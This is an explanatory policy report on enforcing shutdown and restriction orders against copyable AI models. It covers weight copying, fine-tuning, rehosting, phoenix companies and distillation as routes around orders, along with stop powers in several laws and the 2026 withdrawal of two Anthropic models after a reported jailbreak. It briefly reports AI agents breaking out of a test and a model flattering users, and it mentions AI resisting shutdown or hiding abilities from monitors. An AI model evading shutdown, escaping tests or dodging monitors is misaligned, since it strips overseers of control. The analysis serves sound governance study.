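# Enforcing shutdown and restriction orders on AI systems that can be copied or redeployed

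## What does a shutdown order act on, and how can it be escaped?

A shutdown order is a command from a regulator or a court to stop supplying or using a product. A restriction order is milder. It lets the product stay in service, but for fewer people or purposes. Governments have issued such orders for decades against aircraft, chemical plants and medicines, and they have begun to issue them against AI systems. Enforcing an order against an AI system is very different from enforcing one against an aircraft, because the system's working part is a set of numbers, and whoever holds the numbers can copy them, change them, or take them to another country or company.

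### Weights, copies and variants

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large arrangements of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful outputs. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy. Running a model, or inference, means using a computer to calculate the network's answer to a request.

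These steps differ greatly in cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The cost of running them falls in between, and is still an obstacle for the biggest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving or modifying the largest published models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

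Who can copy a model depends on how its developer releases it. Users reach a hosted model through an app or an API (a channel through which one program calls another), while the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. An open-weight model has weights that the developer has published for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with weights, data and code and no conditions on use. In four of the seven, the weights stay with the developer. One of those four lets customers customise the model through the API, so even a customer's own version stops working when the provider switches it off.

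A developer can stop serving an open-weight model but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than 3 million times a month from the public repository Hugging Face. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public.

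Keeping a model hosted is not complete protection, since someone may steal or leak the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known, publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the most capable attackers.

People who hold a model's weights usually modify them. One way is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. It can remove a model's trained refusals while leaving its abilities largely intact. Other modifications include merging, which blends the weights of two or more models, and compressing, which stores the numbers less precisely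 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model made by altering another model's weights is called a derivative model. Hugging Face reportedly hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently derivatives.

Distillation does not require access to the original weights. A developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 teacher examples. The method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best models, but it does spread their capabilities. It also works on hosted models, because the developer needs only their outputs.

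### What an order can demand

A suspension temporarily halts a running service, and the provider of a hosted model can carry it out within hours. A restriction leaves the service running and only limits who can use it or for what. In June 2026, for example, the US government told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut foreign nationals off from two of them. Providers enforce restrictions with account checks and with filters that screen requests and answers. These tools work only when users reach the model through the provider. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filters, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to do.

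Withdrawal and recall, which people often confuse, go further. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, defines both in *Article 3* (European Commission). Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems the provider has already supplied, and is any measure that aims to get them back from deployers, take them out of service or disable them. The Act was amended in 2026, but the wording of both definitions did not change. Because both depend on a measure's aim, a recall that retrieves nothing is still a recall. A "deployer" under the Act is someone who uses a system under their own authority other than for personal, non-professional purposes, which excludes a hobbyist running a downloaded model on a home computer.

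A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model that it built unlawfully, for example from data it had no right to use. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make a wrongdoer hand over ill-gotten profits. A deletion order is supposed to remove the weights permanently, whereas a suspension leaves them with the provider, who can use them again when the order lapses.

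Under the last type of order, a regulator or court bars a person or firm from an activity, whatever product they use. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that where lawyers, doctors and securities brokers must register to practise, the state can punish misconduct by revoking their registration. The United States has no equivalent for AI developers. It requires only ordinary business registration from the companies that make models, and does not register the models themselves.

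### Five escape routes

Each of these orders assumes that a particular file, server or company will stay where it is. That assumption can fail in five basic ways.

1. Copy the weights. An engineer saves the files to a private drive the night before the company deletes its own set.
2. Alter the weights. A developer fine-tunes the banned model for an afternoon and publishes the result under a new name.
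3. Move to another host. A repository takes the files down, and a server in another country offers the same files a week later.
4. Move the business to another legal person. The directors register a new company, transfer the weights and the customers to it, and leave the old company to answer the regulator.
5. Rebuild the capability. A team trains a new model on answers it collected from the banned one, or the same engineers repeat their work for a new employer.

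Rehosting means putting the same or altered weights back into service somewhere else. Regulators in other industries know phoenix companies well. These are new companies that continue an old company's business without taking on its debts and penalties.

A model can escape a shutdown order without anyone deliberately evading it. A person who downloaded an open-weight model a month before the order has not evaded it, because the order was never addressed to them. The same is true of a firm that built a product on a derivative model without knowing where its weights came from. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for what. Regulators will therefore encounter both deliberate evasion and ordinary continued use, and may not be able to tell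 them apart from outside.

The routes also differ in cost. Copying is close to free, and registering a company is cheap. Alteration takes some skill and costs under 1 per cent of the original training, which may still be a large sum for the biggest models. Rehosting a very large model requires finding someone willing to rent out the right chips. Rebuilding is by far the most expensive route if it means training from scratch, although distillation makes it much cheaper.

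### Person, model or infrastructure

An enforcer can target a person, a model or the infrastructure an operator relies on. In law, a person can be a human being (a "natural person") or an organisation such as a company (a "legal person"). The model means the weights, wherever they are. The infrastructure includes repositories, cloud computing firms, app stores and payment companies, which are called intermediaries because they stand between the operator and the public.

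Much of the debate over AI regulation is about what should bring a developer under special rules, which is a related choice. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the rules should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models or uses. In their view, models change too fast to define well, and some dangers, such as a badly guarded trade secret or an unvetted employee, are not properties of a model. The company is a more established and stable target for regulation. This argument is persuasive for a developer that wants to keep trading under its own name for years, but less so for an operator under a shutdown order, who may have strong reasons to become a different company.

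Hadfield's proposal comes closer to targeting the model itself. She would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and would penalise commercial buyers who failed to check that a model's registration was valid. Suspending a model's registration would then require all commercial buyers to stop using it, whichever company had sold them access.

Model weights do nothing until a computer runs them, which is the case for aiming orders at infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people would have to get a dangerous open model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. It argues that the real enforcement problem is offshore. This seems right for very large models and for people who do not yet have the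 files, but the argument is weaker for a smaller model already on someone's own machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) adds that control over an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as browsers and online accounts, is split between its developer, the business that deploys it and the operator of the infrastructure. Each can stop part of the system but none can stop all of it, so activity may continue elsewhere after one of them halts its part.

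The table sets the five routes against the three targets.

| Escape route | Order aimed at the person | Order aimed at the model | Order aimed at infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Defeated if an outsider holds the copy | Still applies, but someone must find the copy | Defeated if the copy runs on private machines |
| Alter the weights | Holds if it bars the activity, not just one named model | Defeated unless it covers derivatives | Weakened: a host checking for the original file misses the variant |
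| Move to another host | Holds | Holds | Defeated |
| Move to another legal person | Defeated unless it reaches successors | Holds | Holds while the new company uses the same host |
| Rebuild the capability | Defeated if former staff do it elsewhere | Defeated: the weights are new | Weakened: hosts see an unfamiliar model |

Here, an order "holds" if it still covers the conduct, even if nobody obeys it or can enforce it.

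Moving a system to another host or to another company gets around only one kind of order, so an enforcer who has ordered against two or three targets still has an order that applies. Combined moves are harder to counter because they can get around several orders at once. For example, a new company that runs a fine-tuned copy on a foreign server avoids orders against the old company, the original model and the original host, and none of these steps is technically difficult.

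### Why a new company is cheap

A regulator must address a fine or stop order to someone with legal duties and, preferably, money. In the AI industry, that is nearly always a company, a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, separately from the people who own and run it. But the hazard that prompted the order lies in the model file, which stays the same when its owner changes. A model that can help with a cyberattack is just as useful to an attacker whether its operator is solvent, bankrupt or newly formed.

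Limited liability widens this gap. Shareholders in a limited company can ordinarily lose only what they put in, so a regulator can't collect the company's unpaid fine from their other property. Suppose nearly all of a small AI company's value lies in its weights, a dozen engineers and a list of customers. The owners move all of these into a new company, leaving $1 million in cash behind, before a regulator fines the old company $50 million and orders it to stop. The regulator collects the $1 million, but the old company has nothing left to pay the other $49 million, and the stop order applies to a company that no longer does anything.

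The owner of a restaurant or a haulage firm can try the same thing, but once the premises or lorries move to a new company, the old one no longer has them. Because model weights can be copied, the old company can keep its set, hand it to a liquidator or even delete it in front of an inspector while the new company runs a duplicate.

The manoeuvre is far easier for a small firm that runs weights it did not train than for a developer with its own data centres, thousands of staff and a well-known brand. The small firm has very little to leave behind, and it may also fall below the threshold for special rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition, written to cover the companies that build the most powerful models, applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up formed last week to serve a copy of one of those models would spend far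 less than that.

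## Which laws let a regulator stop an AI system, and whom do they bind?

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Such a requirement can be a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to halt a system, or a duty to build in a way to stop it. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean statutes, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act.

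The figure of seven out of forty understates how much law there is for stopping AI systems. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes about a single product, companion chatbots. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. Seven of the remaining fifteen have a stop requirement. The survey also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and governments do use general law against AI systems. For example, an export-control directive led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

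For a system that people can copy, what each requirement targets matters more than how many requirements there are. Of the seven instruments, only the EU AI Act, the older of the two Korean statutes and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of it. Only one provision, in the EU AI Act, covers the general-purpose model on which an individual product is built. None of the seven imposes a duty to stop on the repositories from which people download models.

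### The EU's powers over AI systems

The AI Act treats AI systems much like other products, so the main enforcer is a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether goods on sale are safe and lawful. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.

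The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. If it upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. For practices that the Act bans outright, the two periods are 30 and 60 days.

Three related articles deal with high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Article 80 lets an authority act when a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Article 82 covers a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation, and leads to withdrawal or recall if the provider does not correct the problem.

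The Act's definition of "operator" includes providers, importers, distributors and deployers, so an authority could address an order directly to a French company that runs a downloaded model in its business. But Article 79 requires each operator to correct only the systems it has made available itself. An order to the original provider therefore does not cover other firms' copies, and the authority has to find and deal with each of those firms separately. A recall does not cover private users, since they are not deployers. The Act also exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots.

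### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that changed the AI Act's timetable, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current dates. The enforcement powers in Articles 79 to 83 have applied since 2 August 2026. The rules on high-risk systems, including how they are classified, start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products like toys and lifts.

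On a plain reading, Articles 80, 82 and 83 have nothing to apply to yet. An authority can use Article 79 now, but only if it finds a breach of a rule already in force, which mostly means the Article 5 bans and the Article 50 transparency duties. The delay also postpones three duties that Perez counts among the EU's stop requirements. Providers will have to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure, though no public authority will be able to press it, and they will have to withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules. Deployers will have to suspend a system that seems dangerous.

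The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the recital explaining the ban in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when users get round a system's safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures if these are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital's example is "open-source releases". Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, but this one suggests that the EU will expect less corrective action from a developer that has published its weights than from one that still controls access.

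### General-purpose models

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, which can serve many different products. Article 93(1)(c) allows it to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. As Perez points out, the Commission can choose whether to make the request, but a provider that ignores it faces a fine. Under Article 101, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

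Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission act "where necessary and appropriate", without waiting for an incident, but the article binds only the model's provider. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its download page and ask others to delete their copies, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power over people who already have a copy. The Act also defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model means.

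The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive charge of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The Office can order corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. A small firm that serves somebody else's model remains under its national authority. If a banned model spreads to many hosts, the original developer would answer to the AI Office, while the hosts would answer to national authorities in up to 27 countries.

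Fines on the hosts would also be much smaller. The ordinary maximum for breaching operators' duties is again €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, but small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

### Korea, Vietnam, China and California

Korea's older statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, has the widest reach of the seven laws as written. The head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology, which would include a Korean firm running a copy of a foreign model. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because the statute spreads it across the government and creates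 no body to exercise it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds only an order to stop or correct a violation, which the Minister of Science and ICT can issue after an investigation.

Vietnam's law has been in force since March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the competent state agency can require suspension or recall if necessary. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authority can require such a system to be suspended or terminated if it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

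The Chinese measures mainly control content. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The 2026 rules on human-like companions also require a provider to limit or stop its service when it discovers a major security threat, and require app stores to delist offending apps. Each order applies to a particular provider's service, and the same weights can keep running elsewhere.

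California's statute has the narrowest trigger. If a licensee alters a generative model so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee must stop using the model. This is the only stop requirement in the seven instruments that a customer triggers by modifying the system.

| Law | Who may order | Trigger | Who must obey | Copies that others hold |
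|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79–83 | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Risk plus a breach; for high-risk systems, risk alone or missing paperwork | Operators, including business users | Only through separate action against each business |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | The model's provider | No power over the holders |
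| Korea, Informatization Act | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Developers, users and service providers | Yes, if the agency can find the holder |
| Korea, AI Act | Minister of Science and ICT | Violation found by investigation | AI businesses | Only through separate orders to other AI businesses |
| Vietnam, AI Law | Competent state agency | Serious incident; risk alone for older systems until 2027 | Developers and providers; users must assist | Possibly, through the duty to recall |
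| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Cyberspace and other regulators | Serious breach, or refusal to correct | The service provider | No |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A court, at the request of state or local lawyers | Licensee keeps using the model after revocation | The licensee | No, only the licensee's own use |

The Chinese and Vietnamese entries rest on unofficial English translations.

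### How often anything stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms run by a non-profit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read the reports on 1,400 incidents and classified what, if anything, had stopped the system, without seeing the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements, some by personal judgement and the rest by pre-set rules, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (about 80 per cent), nothing stopped the system.

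Of the 241 stops, companies or other private institutions made 76 themselves, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic technical cut-offs stopped 32. The 99 stops ordered by agencies and courts represent about 8 per cent of the systems in the whole sample. The leading examples from agencies came from transport law, which the survey of AI instruments does not cover. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

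Perez also found that in 632 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was possible in principle but nobody had the means. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing more often (30 cases) than legal authority (5 cases).

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was a modest 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The 80 per cent figure is fairly reliable, since it rises to 86 per cent if the contested cases are decided the other way. The split between missing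 law and missing technology is much less reliable, because a coding rule automatically classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

The database collects things that went wrong, so a system that someone quietly switched off in time is unlikely to appear in it. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a fatal crash counts as a stop, but a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots, days after one ran into a child, does not. More importantly for evasion, the study does not track whether a stopped system later came back under another name or on another host.

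### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal statute sets out how an official may order a running AI system to stop. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027, but neither law lets the state interrupt a model.

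The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require the companies it covers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The emergency power would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions or abilities from a monitoring mechanism, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify compliance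 by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and allows the service to resume if the order was a mistake. It also leaves the dangerous file intact, unlike a deletion order. The audit would check whether the company complied with the order, which does not show whether anyone else has a copy.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Breaking the emergency provisions would cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the rest of the Act up to $2 million a day.

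It is doubtful whether the power would have covered the two events the sponsors cite. The first was the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June after the discovery of a way around their safeguards. The bill covers that kind of misuse only if the system itself also behaves in one of the listed ways. In the second, OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill excludes events during "structured testing", so a court would have to decide whether a test is still structured after the agents have broken out of it.

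The definition of "covered entity" is the bigger gap for rehosting. A company must meet three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

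A firm that rents servers, loads a published model that took $150 million of computing to train, and earns $20 million a year selling access would meet the first two conditions but fall $480 million short of the third. A company formed this year has no revenue of its own from last year. The affiliate clause would catch a large developer that moved its model into a new subsidiary, because the two companies' revenues count together, but it would not catch an unrelated buyer. A distilled imitation that was cheap to train would not be a covered technology. The bill has no provision on derivative models, so it is unclear whether the original's training cost counts toward a fine-tuned copy's.

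The Secretary could close much of this gap. The bill requires an update of both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include how companies make a model's weights available, which supports including rehosting firms, and the burden on small businesses, which weighs against it. Even a broad rule would not cover anyone who operates or supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, because the bill exempts them. A volunteer group could therefore keep hosting a banned model free of charge for hobbyists.

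The bill is not law. As of early October 2026, Perez recorded that it had been referred to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and that Moran was its only cosponsor. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### California's "full shutdown"

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, did cover derivatives. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to state in advance when they would do so. According to Perez, a full shutdown covered the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike the federal bill, SB 1047 gave no public authority the power to order a running system to stop.

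Limiting the duty to derivatives under the developer's control is fair to developers, but the duty would have covered a smaller share of a model's copies as the model spread. It would have covered every version of a hosted model that customers could use, but for an open-weight model it would have covered only the developer's own servers and not the thousands of variants that other people had made and were running. SB 1047 would also have placed a separate shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters, which might have covered some of those variants if their users had rented enough computing power.

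## What happened when a government ordered a hosted model withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and that evening Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Both models were hosted, so enforcing the order involved none of the difficulties that copied weights create.

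### The release and the order

Anthropic first shared a model called Mythos in April 2026. It limited access to selected companies and institutions because it thought the model's skill at finding security flaws in software made it too risky to distribute widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing, and Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Fable 5 sent questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

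On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Accounts differ on how much time officials gave the company. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and did not explain the threat. Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, said the administration had asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

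Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary. "Foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, so the rule applied to people living in the country and to some of Anthropic's own staff.

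A provider can block a country fairly well by users' internet addresses, and Anthropic already blocked China. But an address shows where someone is, not their nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Business accounts made this harder because, as Greenberg Traurig notes, many firms build API connections to a model into their sales tools, coding software and automated agents. A request from a Canadian employee in Chicago might therefore reach Anthropic under an American firm's account, with nothing to identify the employee. As a result, access was suspended for all users, although the order restricted only some of them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting everyone out may also have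 served a political purpose, though the technical problem is enough to explain the suspension.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The government's account of this one comes mainly from a post by David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI chief, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's full cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call a route to those abilities minor, since it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

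Officials gave other reasons too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one official said Anthropic's models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The news outlet Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

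Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and mostly harmless. According to the company, it amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic also says that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

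Anthropic later ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

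Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker might have got by pushing further. Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government has published no technical finding, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the bypass gave access to those abilities. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi sides with Anthropic on the facts, since the supposed jailbreak was the instruction "fix this code". He still thinks the company should have taken Fable down when the White House asked.

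### The staged return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained restricted.

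The version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, therefore came back first. This makes some sense because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were. The list also solved the practical problem with the first letter, because Anthropic could now check whether an organisation was on it instead of working out the nationality of each person who worked there.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the need for the shutdown is less clear. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,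 and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced future models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The two sides improvised a staged reopening, conditional on evidence, in private. Perez notes that existing laws on stopping AI contain almost no provisions for this kind of reopening.

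### Is remote use of a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use under the Export Administration Regulations to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new rule would normally need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers. It had never used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

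Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The first ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

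The bigger dispute is whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since its customers abroad received answers and not weights. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use the model does not, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

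The Commerce Department's own record supports that argument. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein observes that the House saw a need for the bill because the controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software.

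One plausible reply is that access gives away some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The essay in the Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises another plausible reply, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code might qualify. But that would justify controlling particular kinds of answer, and the letter controlled the models as a whole. Under current law, Anthropic's customers seem to have had the better case.

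No court has decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The theory would also be harder to apply to published weights, because the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

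### Objections to the process

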